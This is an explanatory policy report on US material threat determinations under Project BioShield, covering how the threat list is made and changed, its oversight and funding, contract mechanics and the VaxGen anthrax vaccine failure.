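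Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, argued in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that officials and commentators had systematically exaggerated what terrorists could do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy organisation, raised a similar concern about Homeland Security's risk assessments, though it credited them with a significant computational advance. It cited 2006 testimony by the director of the National Counterproliferation Center, part of the US intelligence community. The director said the main questions were about the intentions and capabilities of actual adversaries, and that focusing on technology alone could lead people to imagine "nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality".

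Much of the disagreement is about how much of a barrier skill is. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) found that even well-funded past weapons programmes struggled. Their scientists depended on practical knowledge that people pick up by working together and that written instructions do not easily convey. In 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, a research organisation, argued that analysts had overrated this barrier. In their view, people can put much of the necessary knowledge into words, and AI models can then supply it to someone without training.

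The United States has not had a mass-casualty biological attack in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. This record is good evidence against expecting such attacks every few years, but it can hardly distinguish between a low probability and a very low one. If the yearly probability of an attack with the invented agent B were 2%, there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing none in 25 years. For A, at one in 2,000, the chance would be about 99%.

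The sceptics' most relevant argument about material threat determinations concerns feasibility. Evidence that no terrorist group could produce and spread an agent would undermine the scenario behind a determination, while evidence that terrorists have lost interest in the agent would not refute the finding, because a determination does not require an attack to be likely. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work therefore bears more directly on the findings than general complaints about alarmism do. It gives some reason to suspect that the scenarios are too ambitious, but critics cannot use it to show that any particular one is, because they do not have the scenarios.

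### Checking a finding when the evidence is secret

Congress is in the best position to check these assessments, because it receives a yearly list of determinations and prompt notice of each new one. But the U.S. Code does not require the notice to include the underlying assessment, and no committee has to approve the finding. Members who want a classified briefing have to ask for one. The public may not hear about a determination when it is made. Homeland Security, for example, did not announce its determination for the virus that causes COVID-19.

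GAO can go further because its auditors can read classified material. They obtained the assessments for the 2011 audit, and the 2012 report was the public version of a classified one. The law also requires GAO to review the Strategic National Stockpile every five years, examine whether HHS had security and scientific justifications for what it added, and later send an unclassified version of the review to the responsible congressional committees. These reviews could expose a purchase with a weak rationale, but they do not have to cover whether Homeland Security was right to call the agent a material threat.

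The National Academies review shows that independent scientists can examine secret work, at least when the department invites them. Under Homeland Security's rules, however, the officials who had produced the technical material made the first security check of the draft review, so they read the criticism before the public did. They did not prevent publication, and their factual corrections may have been useful, but a department with more to hide could abuse the same procedure.

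### Could a court overturn a determination?

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies, allows courts to set aside final decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful. Courts generally cannot review decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion.

The BioShield provisions of the U.S. Code expressly commit three procurement decisions to HHS's discretion. HHS may decide that a further countermeasure would improve preparedness when it has already bought one for the same purpose, set the total quantity it needs in certain contracts with several suppliers, and extend a deadline for proposals. The provisions contain no such language for the Homeland Security Secretary's finding. A challenger could argue that Congress knew how to rule out court review and chose not to do so for that finding.

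A court might find that the BioShield law leaves these determinations to the discretion of the Secretary of Homeland Security, even without saying so. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a national security law had done this by letting the CIA director dismiss employees whenever he "deemed" it advisable. The BioShield standard is less openly subjective, but a judge would still have trouble deciding whether a threat was "sufficient to affect national security". A claim that the Secretary had skipped a required step, such as consulting HHS, would be easier to judge.

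The challenger would also have to show a concrete injury. A determination does not restrict anyone, and courts rarely let taxpayers sue merely because they object to how the government spends money, so someone who thinks a finding is exaggerated would probably struggle to bring a case. The most plausible plaintiff may be a company that cannot sell its drug through BioShield because the Secretary has *not* made a finding.

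Secrecy would make any court challenge harder. A judge can read classified evidence in private, but the challenger's lawyers might never see it, and the government could try to withhold some of it as a state secret. Even if the challenge succeeded, the court would probably send the decision back to the Secretary, who could give better reasons and reach the same result.

### Do companies influence the findings?

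Companies have an interest in determinations because the government normally can't spend BioShield's fund on a product unless the agent it counters has one. The law gives companies no formal part in the decision, but they could still influence it indirectly, through members of Congress or through the outside experts who advise on assessments, some of whom may have worked for manufacturers.

Companies have more direct contact with officials over purchasing. HHS must meet representatives of relevant industries at least once a year to discuss the stockpile, including future needs. The *New York Times* reported in March 2021 that for most of the previous decade, nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget had gone to one manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions, for its anthrax vaccines, and described the company's extensive lobbying. This reporting is evidence about purchasing and does not show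 that a company influenced the finding on anthrax, which had good grounds in any case because anthrax had already killed people.

There is better evidence that the government's own purchasing plans came before some of the findings, as they did for plague and Ebola. Homeland Security may have reached its conclusions independently, since both diseases were already on the CDC's highest-priority list. But officials who expect a purchase have a reason to favour the finding it requires, even if no company has spoken to them. Records of who attended the workshops, what interests the outside experts declared, and how the scenarios changed between drafts would help show whether this incentive affected the findings.

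## Which agents are on the list, and how does it change?

*21st Century Cures Act*, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) web page about a 2016 law, refers companies to an HHS list of agents that have a determination. The current list is *PHEMCE Priority Threats*, from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that leads PHEMCE.

In September 2026 the list had 22 entries, and an asterisk marked 18 of them as material threats. Homeland Security had made each determination by the date shown below, and may have made some of them earlier.

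| Threat | Determination? | In place by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | About 2004 |
| Smallpox | Yes | About 2004 |
| Botulinum toxin | Yes | About 2004 |
| Radiological and nuclear agents | Yes | About 2004 |
| Multidrug-resistant anthrax | Yes | September 2006 |
| Glanders | Yes | September 2006 |
| Melioidosis | Yes | September 2006 |
| Tularemia | Yes | September 2006 |
| Typhus | Yes | September 2006 |
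| Plague | Yes | September 2006 |
| Ebola virus | Yes | September 2006 |
| Marburg virus | Yes | September 2006 |
| Nerve agents | Yes | 2017–18 |
| Cyanide salts | Yes | 2017–18 |
| Hydrogen cyanide | Yes | 2017–18 |
| Vesicants (blister agents such as mustard gas) | Yes | 2017–18 |
| SARS-related coronavirus, including the COVID-19 virus | Yes | October 2020 |
| Pharmaceutical-based agents, including opioids | Yes | 2024 |
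| Pandemic influenza | No | – |
| Emerging infectious diseases | No | – |
| Chlorine | No | – |
| Phosgene | No | – |

The agents and asterisks match those in ASPR's *PHEMCE High-Priority Threats* (2024), an appendix to that year's PHEMCE plan. The coronavirus date comes from FDA's records. On 22 October 2020, FDA gave the maker of remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug, a voucher for faster review of a later product. FDA could award that kind of voucher only for a drug against a material threat.

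### Priorities without a determination

An agent can get onto the list without a determination if PHEMCE's leaders think it could threaten national health security. Being listed makes it a priority for planning and research but does not let HHS spend the Special Reserve Fund on it.

This may not matter much for pandemic influenza. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2007 that HHS paid for its pandemic flu purchases with other money.

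PHEMCE added chlorine and phosgene, two industrial gases that damage the lungs, to its list of high-priority threats in its 2017–18 plan. The list survives in a blog post, Global & Disaster Medicine's *PHEMCE High-Priority Threats*. The reasons for adding them included recent reports of deliberate use as weapons, accidental releases, and how easily people could get such chemicals from industry. Chlorine's lack of a determination is puzzling because PHEMCE was responding partly to real attacks, while Marburg virus got a determination without one.

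Homeland Security had probably looked at gases of this kind long before. In June 2011, GAO listed HHS's modelling reports, which start from Homeland Security's exposure figures, and one of them covered "pulmonary agents", the group that includes chlorine and phosgene. The Secretary may have decided that a chlorine attack would be too local to affect national security, but that is a guess. HHS had also modelled nerve agents, cyanide-type agents and vesicants by June 2011, and those received determinations only later.

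### Why the totals differ

Homeland Security made its first four determinations before or shortly after the BioShield Act became law in July 2004. They covered anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, and radiological and nuclear agents. In a notice published on 8 September 2006, HHS (2006) still counted only these four and explained that it had pursued the highest-priority threats for which fairly advanced products already existed. The early determinations therefore matched what companies could nearly supply, but this does not show that Homeland Security chose the agents for that reason.

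Later in September 2006, Homeland Security issued nine more determinations, for multidrug-resistant anthrax, glanders, melioidosis, tularemia, typhus, plague, and the Ebola, Marburg and Junin viruses. This brought the total to 13, the figure the Congressional Research Service gave in June 2007.

GAO's count of 14 in June 2011 is one higher than the Congressional Research Service's earlier count, though Homeland Security had added no agents in between. The counts differ because GAO treated radiological and nuclear agents as two determinations rather than one.

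The total had reportedly reached 15 by early 2013, but this is harder to check. HHS's *2012 PHEMCE Implementation Plan* (2012), from December 2012, listed 15 agents as high-priority threats, in addition to emerging infectious diseases. HHS said the list included every agent with a determination, but did not mark which ones had them. Removing Junin virus from GAO's 14 agents and adding cyanide and nerve agents would make 15. This reconstruction is plausible, but it depends on whether Junin was dropped.

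Today's count also depends on how the agents are grouped. The list has 18 asterisked entries, or 19 if radiological and nuclear agents count separately. The total falls by one if the two cyanide entries count as a single threat.

### What happened to Junin virus?

Junin virus, which rodents carry in Argentina, causes a haemorrhagic fever. It was among the nine agents of September 2006 and still on GAO's list in June 2011, but it is not on the 2026 list.

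Junin had already gone from HHS's published lists by 2012. HHS's *2012 Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) Strategy* (2012) left it out of a box of high-priority threats. That is weak evidence, because the box mixed agents that had determinations with agents that might not. (It also had asterisks, but those marked agents against which HHS had made good progress and which would get less attention over time.)

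The December 2012 plan is better evidence. In it, HHS wrote that its list included "all those determined by DHS to pose a material threat", and Junin was not on the list. Read literally, this means that the determination ended after June 2011, but it could also be a careless footnote. Neither document mentions a withdrawal, so whether the Secretary withdrew the finding is unconfirmed.

Junin may also be missing from the current page because officials stopped naming it separately, which would not require the Secretary to withdraw a determination. ASPR now gives priority to whole families of emerging pathogens, including the arenaviruses, to which Junin belongs. The list of current determinations that Congress receives each March should settle the question. A company with a Junin drug could also ask FDA or HHS, since both accept enquiries about whether a particular agent has a determination.

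### Getting on and off the list

Only the Secretary of Homeland Security can make a material threat determination, which the list marks with an asterisk. HHS can ask for an assessment, but PHEMCE's leaders cannot make the determination.

It is less clear how agents are removed from the list. FDA's *Material Threat Medical Countermeasure Priority Review Vouchers* (2018), a draft guide for companies, includes the question of how agents are "added to or subtracted from the list", but FDA's answer covers only who makes determinations, not how an agent is removed.

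The Secretary can probably remove an agent from the list. The statute requires an ongoing assessment of which agents "present" a material threat, and an agent that once presented a threat may no longer do so. The yearly report to Congress covers *current* determinations, which suggests that determinations can end. Federal agencies can also generally reverse their own decisions if they explain why.

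The statute sets no expiry date for determinations, so the Secretary does not have to reconsider them. A determination from September 2006 can still support a purchase in 2026, even if nobody has since reviewed the attack scenario behind it. By contrast, GAO reported in 2011 that Homeland Security had been updating its terrorism risk assessments every two years and planned to update them every four years from then on, partly to account for changes in the probability of an attack.

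Developers benefit from the lack of an expiry date. A company that starts work on a plague vaccine needs plague to be on the list when the vaccine is finished, years later. FDA's voucher rules show what could go wrong. The agent had to be on the list on the day FDA approved the drug, so if the Secretary had removed it a week earlier, the company would have lost a valuable voucher. (FDA's authority to award these vouchers ended after 1 October 2023.)

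The drawback is that the list is likely to grow even if the threats do not. A Secretary who removes an agent risks being blamed if someone later uses it, while keeping it on the list carries little risk, because a determination does not oblige anyone to buy a countermeasure. Of the 14 agents that GAO named in 2011, 13 still have their determinations. A mandatory review every few years, with each determination staying in force unless the Secretary withdrew it, would solve much of this problem without deterring developers.

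### Did new findings wait for new knowledge?

In April 2007, HHS published a plan for countermeasures against twelve biological agents, volatile nerve agents, and radiological and nuclear threats (HHS 2007). HHS predicted in the plan that Homeland Security would issue no more determinations unless technology advances or "our understanding of the potential threats changes".

Companies and members of Congress complained that Homeland Security was too slow in making material threat determinations. Two House bills, from James Langevin and Bennie Thompson, would have required the department to assess, by the end of 2007, every known CBRN agent likely to pose a significant threat. The Congressional Research Service doubted that more determinations would speed up purchasing, since HHS had not yet awarded contracts for all the agents that already had a determination.

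The prediction held for at least four years. Homeland Security added no agents between September 2006 and June 2011.

The chemical determinations that followed are hard to explain by new technology. Armies used mustard gas in the First World War, and chemists developed the first nerve agents in the 1930s. HHS was already planning for nerve agents in 2007, before those agents had a determination. Officials may have received new intelligence or better exposure estimates after 2011, and either would count as a change in understanding. But every new assessment changes what officials understand to some degree, so the prediction could hardly fail if all such changes count.

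The chemical agents look like exceptions if HHS meant that the list would change only after an important scientific or intelligence finding. A simpler explanation for their later addition is that Homeland Security had not finished assessing them in 2007. HHS also made little allowance for events like the pandemic caused by a new coronavirus, which changed the list more than any advance in weapons technology did.

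### Should BioShield's money depend on the list?

Jacob Swett and Aman Patel want Congress to let HHS spend the Special Reserve Fund on countermeasures against agents that have no material threat determination. They make the case in *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, a proposal on rebuilding.tech. Both work for Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that tries to speed up technologies for defending against future biological threats.

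Swett and Patel argue that the law ties hundreds of millions of dollars a year to a "narrow, outdated list", and that Homeland Security has been slow to add to it. They also criticise developing a separate drug for each germ. They want PHEMCE to invest in measures that protect against many germs at once, such as air filters, better respirators and far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that could disinfect occupied rooms.

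The complaint that the process is slow is partly right. Homeland Security went almost five years without adding an agent, and it added nerve agents at least four years after HHS had started planning for them. But the coronavirus received a determination within the first year of the pandemic, so the process can move quickly when officials want it to.

Dropping the list would probably do less for air filters and respirators than Swett and Patel hope. A respirator that keeps out any airborne germ also keeps out anthrax spores and smallpox virus, which already have determinations. A bigger obstacle may be that BioShield buys drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and an ultraviolet lamp in an office ceiling may not count as any of them. The fund is also for purchases, so it would not pay for much of the early research these technologies still need.

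This weakens the comparison Swett and Patel draw with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA started mostly with space projects after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, then moved into computing, biology and other fields. Swett and Patel argue that the United States might not have been first to develop stealth aircraft or mRNA technology if the law had confined the agency to space. That is a good argument for giving researchers freedom, but it is weaker when applied to a fund for filling a stockpile, where a wrong guess can leave the government with medicine it does not need.

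HHS cannot use the BioShield fund to buy a drug or vaccine for a single unlisted germ until the Secretary makes a material threat determination for that germ. Nipah virus, for example, has no determination, although it kills a large share of the people it infects and belongs to a family that ASPR treats as a priority, the paramyxoviruses.

Limited funding is part of the case for keeping the restriction. ASPR (2026) estimated in August that preparing well for all the priority threats would cost $66.9 billion over five years, and that funding at the 2026 level would fall $33.5 billion short. Making more agents eligible would not increase funding, so each new purchase would probably displace another. But the list does little to ration the money, because HHS already has to choose among 18 eligible entries.

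A better reason to keep the list is that it involves a second department. HHS chooses the products, but it cannot spend the fund until Homeland Security, which has the intelligence, formally identifies the threat and Congress is notified. Without that step, HHS would both judge the threat and choose what to buy, and a company hoping to sell a product would need to persuade only one department.

Homeland Security could make the list somewhat more flexible without a new law by making determinations for groups of related agents, as it already does for nerve agents, vesicants and SARS-related coronavirus. Congress could also let HHS spend a small, fixed share of the fund on unlisted agents. Either change would help with the Nipah problem and keep most of the check. Swett and Patel suggest using the reauthorisation of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main federal law on preparing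 for health emergencies. Congress was still considering the reauthorisation in August 2026.

### Named agents or a way to compare viruses

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is the HHS office that funds late-stage development of countermeasures and runs BioShield purchases. It has a more flexible tool for choosing which emerging viruses to work on. *A Framework for Assessing Viral Pathogens* (*Health Security*, 2025) describes this tool, which analysts use to assess and compare the threats from different viruses based on public information. They can add or remove factors and update an assessment after a new outbreak.

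Suppose a virus that had rarely passed between people began to spread through a city. BARDA's analysts could revise their assessment as soon as they had the data, but the list of material threats would not change until the Secretary made a determination.

The framework should also be easier to check, because an outside virologist can look up public data and dispute the result, which is impossible with a classified material threat assessment. But an analyst who is free to drop factors could leave out the one that makes a favourite project look unimportant, so outsiders would need to know which factors BARDA used each time, and why.

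The framework could not replace the list. It covers only viruses, not anthrax or nerve gas, and public data will show little about an enemy's secret plans. It also gives companies a less dependable signal, because its comparisons may change after the next outbreak. A lasting yes or no is more useful to a firm deciding whether to spend ten years on a vaccine.

HHS could use the two approaches together. By its 2017–18 plan, PHEMCE had developed a risk framework to help decide which emerging pathogens to name as priorities. BARDA's tool could similarly help HHS decide which viruses to ask Homeland Security to assess.

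It would make sense to ask for a determination early. BARDA can support the development of a drug for an emerging virus that has no determination, but HHS cannot buy the finished drug with the Special Reserve Fund until the virus has one. Without it, the company may lose the customer it developed the drug for.

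## What does a determination set in motion?

After the Homeland Security Secretary makes a determination, HHS makes most of the remaining decisions, and none of them is automatic. HHS can conclude that the country needs no special medicine for the agent, that it already has one, or that no product is worth buying. The determination stays in force in each case.

### From a threat to a product

The process can end at the first step, when HHS decides whether countermeasures against an agent are necessary. HHS could accept that the agent is a material threat and still see no need for a special drug if most patients would recover with ordinary hospital care.

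If HHS finds countermeasures necessary, it consults Homeland Security and reviews the products that might work. It may find that an antibiotic already on sale is good enough, and buy it with the stockpile's ordinary budget. Since 2006 the U.S. Code has required HHS to have a process for publishing the results of these reviews, except where they would reveal a weakness in the country's defences. That exception could cover many of the results, because a list of agents with no treatment would help anyone choosing a weapon.

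If the right product does not exist, or FDA has approved it only for another use, the two Secretaries may jointly ask the President to approve a call for development. As far as practicable, their proposal must include the number of doses the government expects to buy, an estimated price, and minimum standards of safety and effectiveness. If the President agrees, the Secretaries announce these terms to potential developers and commit the Special Reserve Fund to buying the first product that meets the conditions. This commitment is weaker than a contract because it depends on Congress providing the money. The Secretaries don't have to propose a call, so the development of a treatment for an agent can be delayed indefinitely.

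Under the original Act, HHS needed presidential approval for every call for development and every purchase. The two Secretaries had to recommend each purchase jointly, and the President had delegated the decision to the director of the Office of Management and Budget, as the Congressional Research Service explained in 2007. The 21st Century Cures Act ended the approval requirement for purchases in December 2016, but calls for development still need the President's approval.

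The change removed a delay, but it also removed the budget office's reasonable check on whether a drug was worth its price. Homeland Security lost influence too, because HHS now only has to consult it about a purchase, not get its signature. The determination is therefore usually Homeland Security's only chance to block the purchase of an existing product.

In choosing a product, HHS must consider how much the stockpile needs, whether a manufacturer could deliver that amount within ten years, and whether the product lacks a significant commercial market. FDA need not have approved the product yet, but the data must support a reasonable conclusion that it will qualify for approval within ten years (eight until 2013). A drug tested only in mice would probably fail this test, and if there were no better candidate for a threat agent, the process for that agent would go no further.

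HHS must tell four congressional committees about each decision to use the fund, including which other suppliers it rejected and why. HHS does not need their approval. BARDA then runs the purchase and can limit the competition if only a few suppliers could do the job.

By June 2007, HHS had awarded BioShield contracts only for the four threats with the earliest determinations. The nine agents added in September 2006 had no contracts of their own, but nine months is a short time in drug development, so this does not mean HHS had rejected them.

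### A customer, but no guarantee of success

A BioShield contract gives a company a buyer but leaves it with most of the risk that the drug fails. The company's share of that risk depends on when HHS pays.

Suppose HHS signs a $500 million contract for one million courses of a drug, at $500 each. HHS normally pays nothing until it receives an acceptable part of the order, but current law allows two kinds of earlier payment. HHS may advance up to 10% of the contract, or $50 million, if it decides that the project needs the money to succeed. The company must repay this advance if it fails to perform. The contract may also provide 5%, or $25 million, for each milestone the company reaches, such as finishing a safety trial. The company keeps these milestone payments even if the drug later fails, but they cannot total more than half the contract, or $250 million.

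It is not entirely clear whether the $50 million advance counts towards the ceiling. The contract has room for eight milestone payments if it does and ten if it doesn't. With ten, the company could receive $300 million before delivering anything. Either way, HHS pays the rest as the drug arrives.

If the drug failed after the company had received the advance and reached three milestones, it would keep the $75 million in milestone payments but would probably have to return the $50 million advance. If it had spent $200 million on development and had to return the advance, it would lose $125 million.

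Whether a company should accept such a contract depends on the odds. Suppose the drug has a 40% chance of working and costs $200 million to develop. Making the million courses would cost another $100 million, so a completed sale would bring in $400 million after production costs. Suppose also that without a contract there is a 30% chance that the government would buy the finished drug, and that if the drug fails, it fails after three milestones.

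| Arrangement | Calculation ($ million) | Expected profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.4 × 0.3 × 400 − 200 | −$152 million |
| Contract that pays only on delivery | 0.4 × 400 − 200 | −$40 million |
| Contract with milestone payments | 0.4 × 400 + 0.6 × 75 − 200 | +$5 million |

With these numbers, a guaranteed customer reduces the project's expected loss, but the project still loses money on average. Milestone payments make it barely profitable on average, though a firm with a better use for $200 million would still decline. The original Act allowed only the repayable 10% advance, and Congress added milestone payments in December 2006. BARDA can reduce the company's risk further by paying for some of the development.

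A BioShield contract does not fully guarantee a purchase, because HHS can cancel it if the company misses a milestone. HHS did this in December 2006 with an $878 million order for anthrax vaccine, then the largest BioShield contract. Under general contracting rules, the government can also end a contract for its own convenience, although the company can usually recover its costs. If a company delivers a drug before FDA approves it, HHS may pay a reduced price and then pay more after approval. Contracts normally last up to five years, but HHS can allow ten at the outset for difficult work.

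The promise covers only the quantity in the contract, and medicines expire. After FDA approves a product, HHS may stop buying it with BioShield money and pay for replacements from the stockpile's annual budget. Two products made this switch in fiscal year 2025, and up to eleven more could do so by 2029, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). ASPR's figures for individual products imply that replacing them would cost $947 million in 2029 alone, almost as much as the stockpile's entire 2026 budget of $1 billion. ASPR also gives a total of $854 million for these transitions and replacements, which is hard to reconcile with the individual figures. ASPR warned that without more money, the country could lose products that have no commercial market. A company considering a BioShield contract therefore has to consider whether HHS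 will buy from it again.

### Ten years of money, then one year at a time

Congress appropriated BioShield's original $5.593 billion all at once but released it in stages. Officials could commit no more than $890 million in fiscal year 2004 and no more than $3.418 billion by the end of 2008. The remaining $2.175 billion became available in 2009. Congress later took back $25 million. Because Congress had appropriated the money in advance, a company that started work in 2005 could see that the funds for a delivery in 2010 already existed.

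This arrangement ended with fiscal year 2013. Congress then authorised $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018, and later $7.1 billion for 2019 to 2028. An authorisation only permits funding, and Congress decides each year how much to provide. Up to half of the $7.1 billion may go to BARDA's development work.

BioShield received $850 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $825 million the year before, according to ASPR (2026). That would cover the hypothetical $500 million contract and 70% of another. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026) records two lapses in funding before the full-year law took effect on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year.

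Annual funding makes the government a less dependable customer. HHS can commit money when it signs a contract, but a company starting development today cannot know how much Congress will provide when its drug is ready for one. The advance fund, however, left large sums unused. In June 2007, almost three years after the Act became law, HHS still had about $4 billion left to commit. Annual budgets let Congress move such sums to more urgent needs. As a partial safeguard, whenever HHS has less than $1.5 billion available for purchases, it must report the effects to Congress.

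ASPR's estimate of a $33.5 billion shortfall over five years assumes that funding stays at the level the President proposed for 2026, but Congress provided more. BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza together received about $2.2 billion, compared with a proposed $1.8 billion, and the stockpile received $1 billion instead of $750 million. If Congress kept to those amounts through 2029, the gap would shrink by about $2.7 billion, to roughly $31 billion. ASPR also estimated the need without considering other claims on the budget, so its total is closer to what it would like to have than to what Congress might plausibly provide.

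Many provisions of the wider preparedness law expired in September 2023, and Congress extended several of them only until 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). Representatives Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn introduced a reauthorisation bill on 24 November 2026. In announcing it, they blamed the lapse for uncertainty among health agencies and manufacturers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). The lapse has not stopped BioShield, which Congress has authorised through 2028 and continued to fund.

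### A prize for getting a drug approved

Until October 2023, a determination could also help a company earn a priority review voucher, which speeds up FDA's review of a later drug. FDA aims to decide priority applications within six months instead of ten. A company could use its voucher on any drug or sell it to another firm, and vouchers of this general kind have sold for around $100 million. Eli Lilly used one for Mounjaro, a diabetes drug. A company that uses a voucher also pays FDA an extra fee, about $2.5 million in fiscal year 2025.

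To earn a voucher, a company needed a drug that countered a material threat, itself qualified for priority review, and contained no active ingredient that FDA had already approved. A company could therefore lose its chance at a voucher if a rival first won approval for a drug with the same ingredient. Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, noted in 2018 that diagnostic tests and other devices did not qualify, although BioShield can buy them. FDA would give companies only a non-binding opinion in advance on whether a drug qualified.

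A voucher rewarded approval whether or not HHS bought the drug, and it used none of BioShield's money. But its value depended on what other companies would pay to get an unrelated drug to market sooner, so a badly needed treatment earned no more than a marginal one. FDA also had to speed up its review of that unrelated drug.

FDA awarded nine of these vouchers, four of them for COVID-19 products. One of the others went to StrataGraft, a skin product for severe burns, presumably because a nuclear explosion would burn many people. FDA lists four vouchers as used, and the other five do not expire. BioCentury's *Spending law a rebuke to proposed White House biomedical cuts* (2026) reported that Congress revived a separate voucher program for children's diseases in February 2026, but Congress does not appear to have revived this one.

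### Emergency use without an emergency

A determination can help doctors and laboratories get products that FDA has not approved, even though it does not declare an emergency. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lists several grounds for emergency use. Most involve an actual emergency or a significant potential for one, but since 2013 a material threat determination has also been a ground.

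After the determination, the HHS Secretary must still declare that circumstances justify emergency use. FDA must then find, for each product, that there is reason to believe it may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

HHS took this route in August 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It let laboratories use unapproved tests for the virus, relying on the determination that Homeland Security had made in September 2006. Nobody had yet caught Ebola in the United States, and HHS did not have to claim that the country faced an emergency.

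An emergency use authorisation may also let HHS buy a product for a threat that is not on the list. Under the BioShield law, the products that the fund can buy include those FDA has authorised for emergency use, and that part of the definition does not mention a material threat. Read literally, it would let HHS use the fund to buy a Nipah drug with an emergency authorisation, even though Nipah has no determination. Other parts of the law are written as if countermeasures address threats on the list, so a lawyer could argue against this reading.

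### Who may keep the agent

A determination does not restrict what anyone may possess. A laboratory that stores plague bacteria has the same duties after a determination as before it, because those duties come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run under separate laws.

Laboratories must register with the programme before they possess, use or transfer an agent on its list, and the FBI screens the people who will have access. According to ASPR, the CDC's own work on botulinum toxin requires it to keep an inventory of toxins and strains, maintain staff security clearances and pass outside assessments.

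The select agent list overlaps only partly with the list of material threats. Ricin, Nipah virus and foot-and-mouth disease virus, which threatens livestock far more than people, are select agents without determinations. Nerve agents and radioactive materials have determinations but are controlled under other laws, because the select agent programme covers only biological agents and toxins. The two departments must review the select agent list at least every two years, but there is no such deadline for reviewing determinations.

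Keeping the lists separate makes sense because restricting access to an agent and buying medicine for it solve different problems. Only two laboratories in the world are approved to work with live smallpox virus, and one of them belongs to the CDC. The government still buys smallpox vaccine in case someone has a secret stock or recreates the virus.

If officials wrongly put an agent on the select agent list, every laboratory that studies it must pay for security, including laboratories looking for a treatment. A mistaken material threat determination, by contrast, costs little until HHS spends money because of it.

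## What has been bought on the strength of these findings?

HHS awarded the first BioShield contract on 4 November 2004, less than four months after the Act became law. VaxGen, a small California company that had never licensed a vaccine, was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million, or $11.70 a dose. That would have been enough for 25 million people at three doses each, but VaxGen never delivered any.

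### Why the VaxGen contract failed

The United States already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, but a full course took six doses over 18 months. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) wanted a vaccine that worked in three doses or fewer. In 2002 and 2003 it hired both VaxGen and a British firm, Avecia, to develop one, so that the project could continue if one firm failed, and it reimbursed their costs. GAO, which investigated VaxGen's failure in 2007, considered this a sensible approach.

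HHS then ordered the vaccine before VaxGen had finished developing it. The company was at least a year from completing the trials that would determine the dose, and was still testing whether the vaccine would keep in storage. An HHS official put the chance of success at 80% to 90%. A senior VaxGen official told the auditors that the company had put it at 10% to 15%. Industry experts thought a vaccine at that stage had about a 30% chance and was five to eight years from completion, but the contract required the first 25 million doses within two years.

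The government could expect about 64 million doses on average (75 million × 0.85) at the midpoint of the HHS official's range, but about 9 million at the midpoint of VaxGen's. HHS had no objective test of how mature the vaccine was, so nobody had to reconcile the two estimates.

VaxGen's officials said they had signed because they were counting on HHS to be flexible about the deadline, and in May 2006 HHS gave them two more years. But VaxGen never had more than 120 employees, and its chief scientist left during the trials. Because HHS would pay only on delivery, the company also had to raise money from investors for any extra work. NIAID convened a panel of experts on the storage problem, but nobody carried out the work the panel recommended. NIAID said VaxGen had declined its offer to pay for outside experts, while VaxGen said NIAID had refused to pay.

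The requirements also became stricter. VaxGen had to deliver a vaccine that doctors could use in an emergency, but FDA did not issue draft guidance on emergency use until seven months after the award. NIAID had assumed the vaccine would need to be about 30% of the way to a licence, but under the new guidance it thought the figure was 85% to 90%. In the meantime, HHS had bought BioThrax as a stopgap, and FDA told VaxGen in January 2006 that doctors would use its vaccine only after the BioThrax ran out.

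VaxGen blamed its delays on the changing requirements, which probably explain some of the lost time but not the cancellation. In November 2006 the FDA halted the next trial because VaxGen had not shown that the vaccine was stable enough, a problem that dated from its first development contract. The company missed its deadline for starting the trial, and HHS cancelled the order in December.

HHS paid VaxGen only $1.5 million, according to Kadlec, so paying on delivery protected taxpayers. But FDA did not license a newer anthrax vaccine until 2023, and that product, Cyfendus, is BioThrax with an added ingredient to strengthen the immune response. VaxGen could not make the vaccine HHS ordered, but none of the problems GAO identified involved Homeland Security's finding on anthrax.

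### The creation of BARDA

Congress created BARDA in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which became law on 19 December 2006. Congress was responding to VaxGen's earlier delays and to broader complaints about how HHS ran BioShield, which the Congressional Research Service described as part of the reason for creating BARDA. The cancellation of VaxGen's contract cannot have prompted the law, because HHS's termination letter has the same date.

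The law addressed what drug companies call the "valley of death", the stage when a product looks promising but the company must still pay for large trials and work out how to manufacture it at scale. BARDA could now pay for that work directly, from a separate fund, before HHS committed to buying the product. The same law allowed milestone payments on BioShield contracts. Some experts had recommended copying DARPA, which funds risky projects for a few years at a time and renews those that meet their targets. The Congressional Research Service noted that BARDA could use similar contracts.

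HHS gave BARDA's powers to the office that already ran BioShield, despite concerns about that office's performance, and planned to rename the office.

By late 2012 BARDA and its predecessor had spent $1.6 billion supporting 80 candidate products. They had ended 19 development contracts because companies missed milestones or products failed in testing. Officials discovered these problems before ordering millions of doses, so the failures were not necessarily a bad sign.

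But much of the development money came from the fund that Congress had set aside for purchases. Starting in 2009, Congress moved large sums from that fund into development and smaller sums into pandemic influenza and basic research. The Congressional Research Service (2014) reported that by June 2014 Congress had cancelled or transferred $2.291 billion, or 41% of the original $5.593 billion, leaving less for finished products than companies could have expected in 2005.

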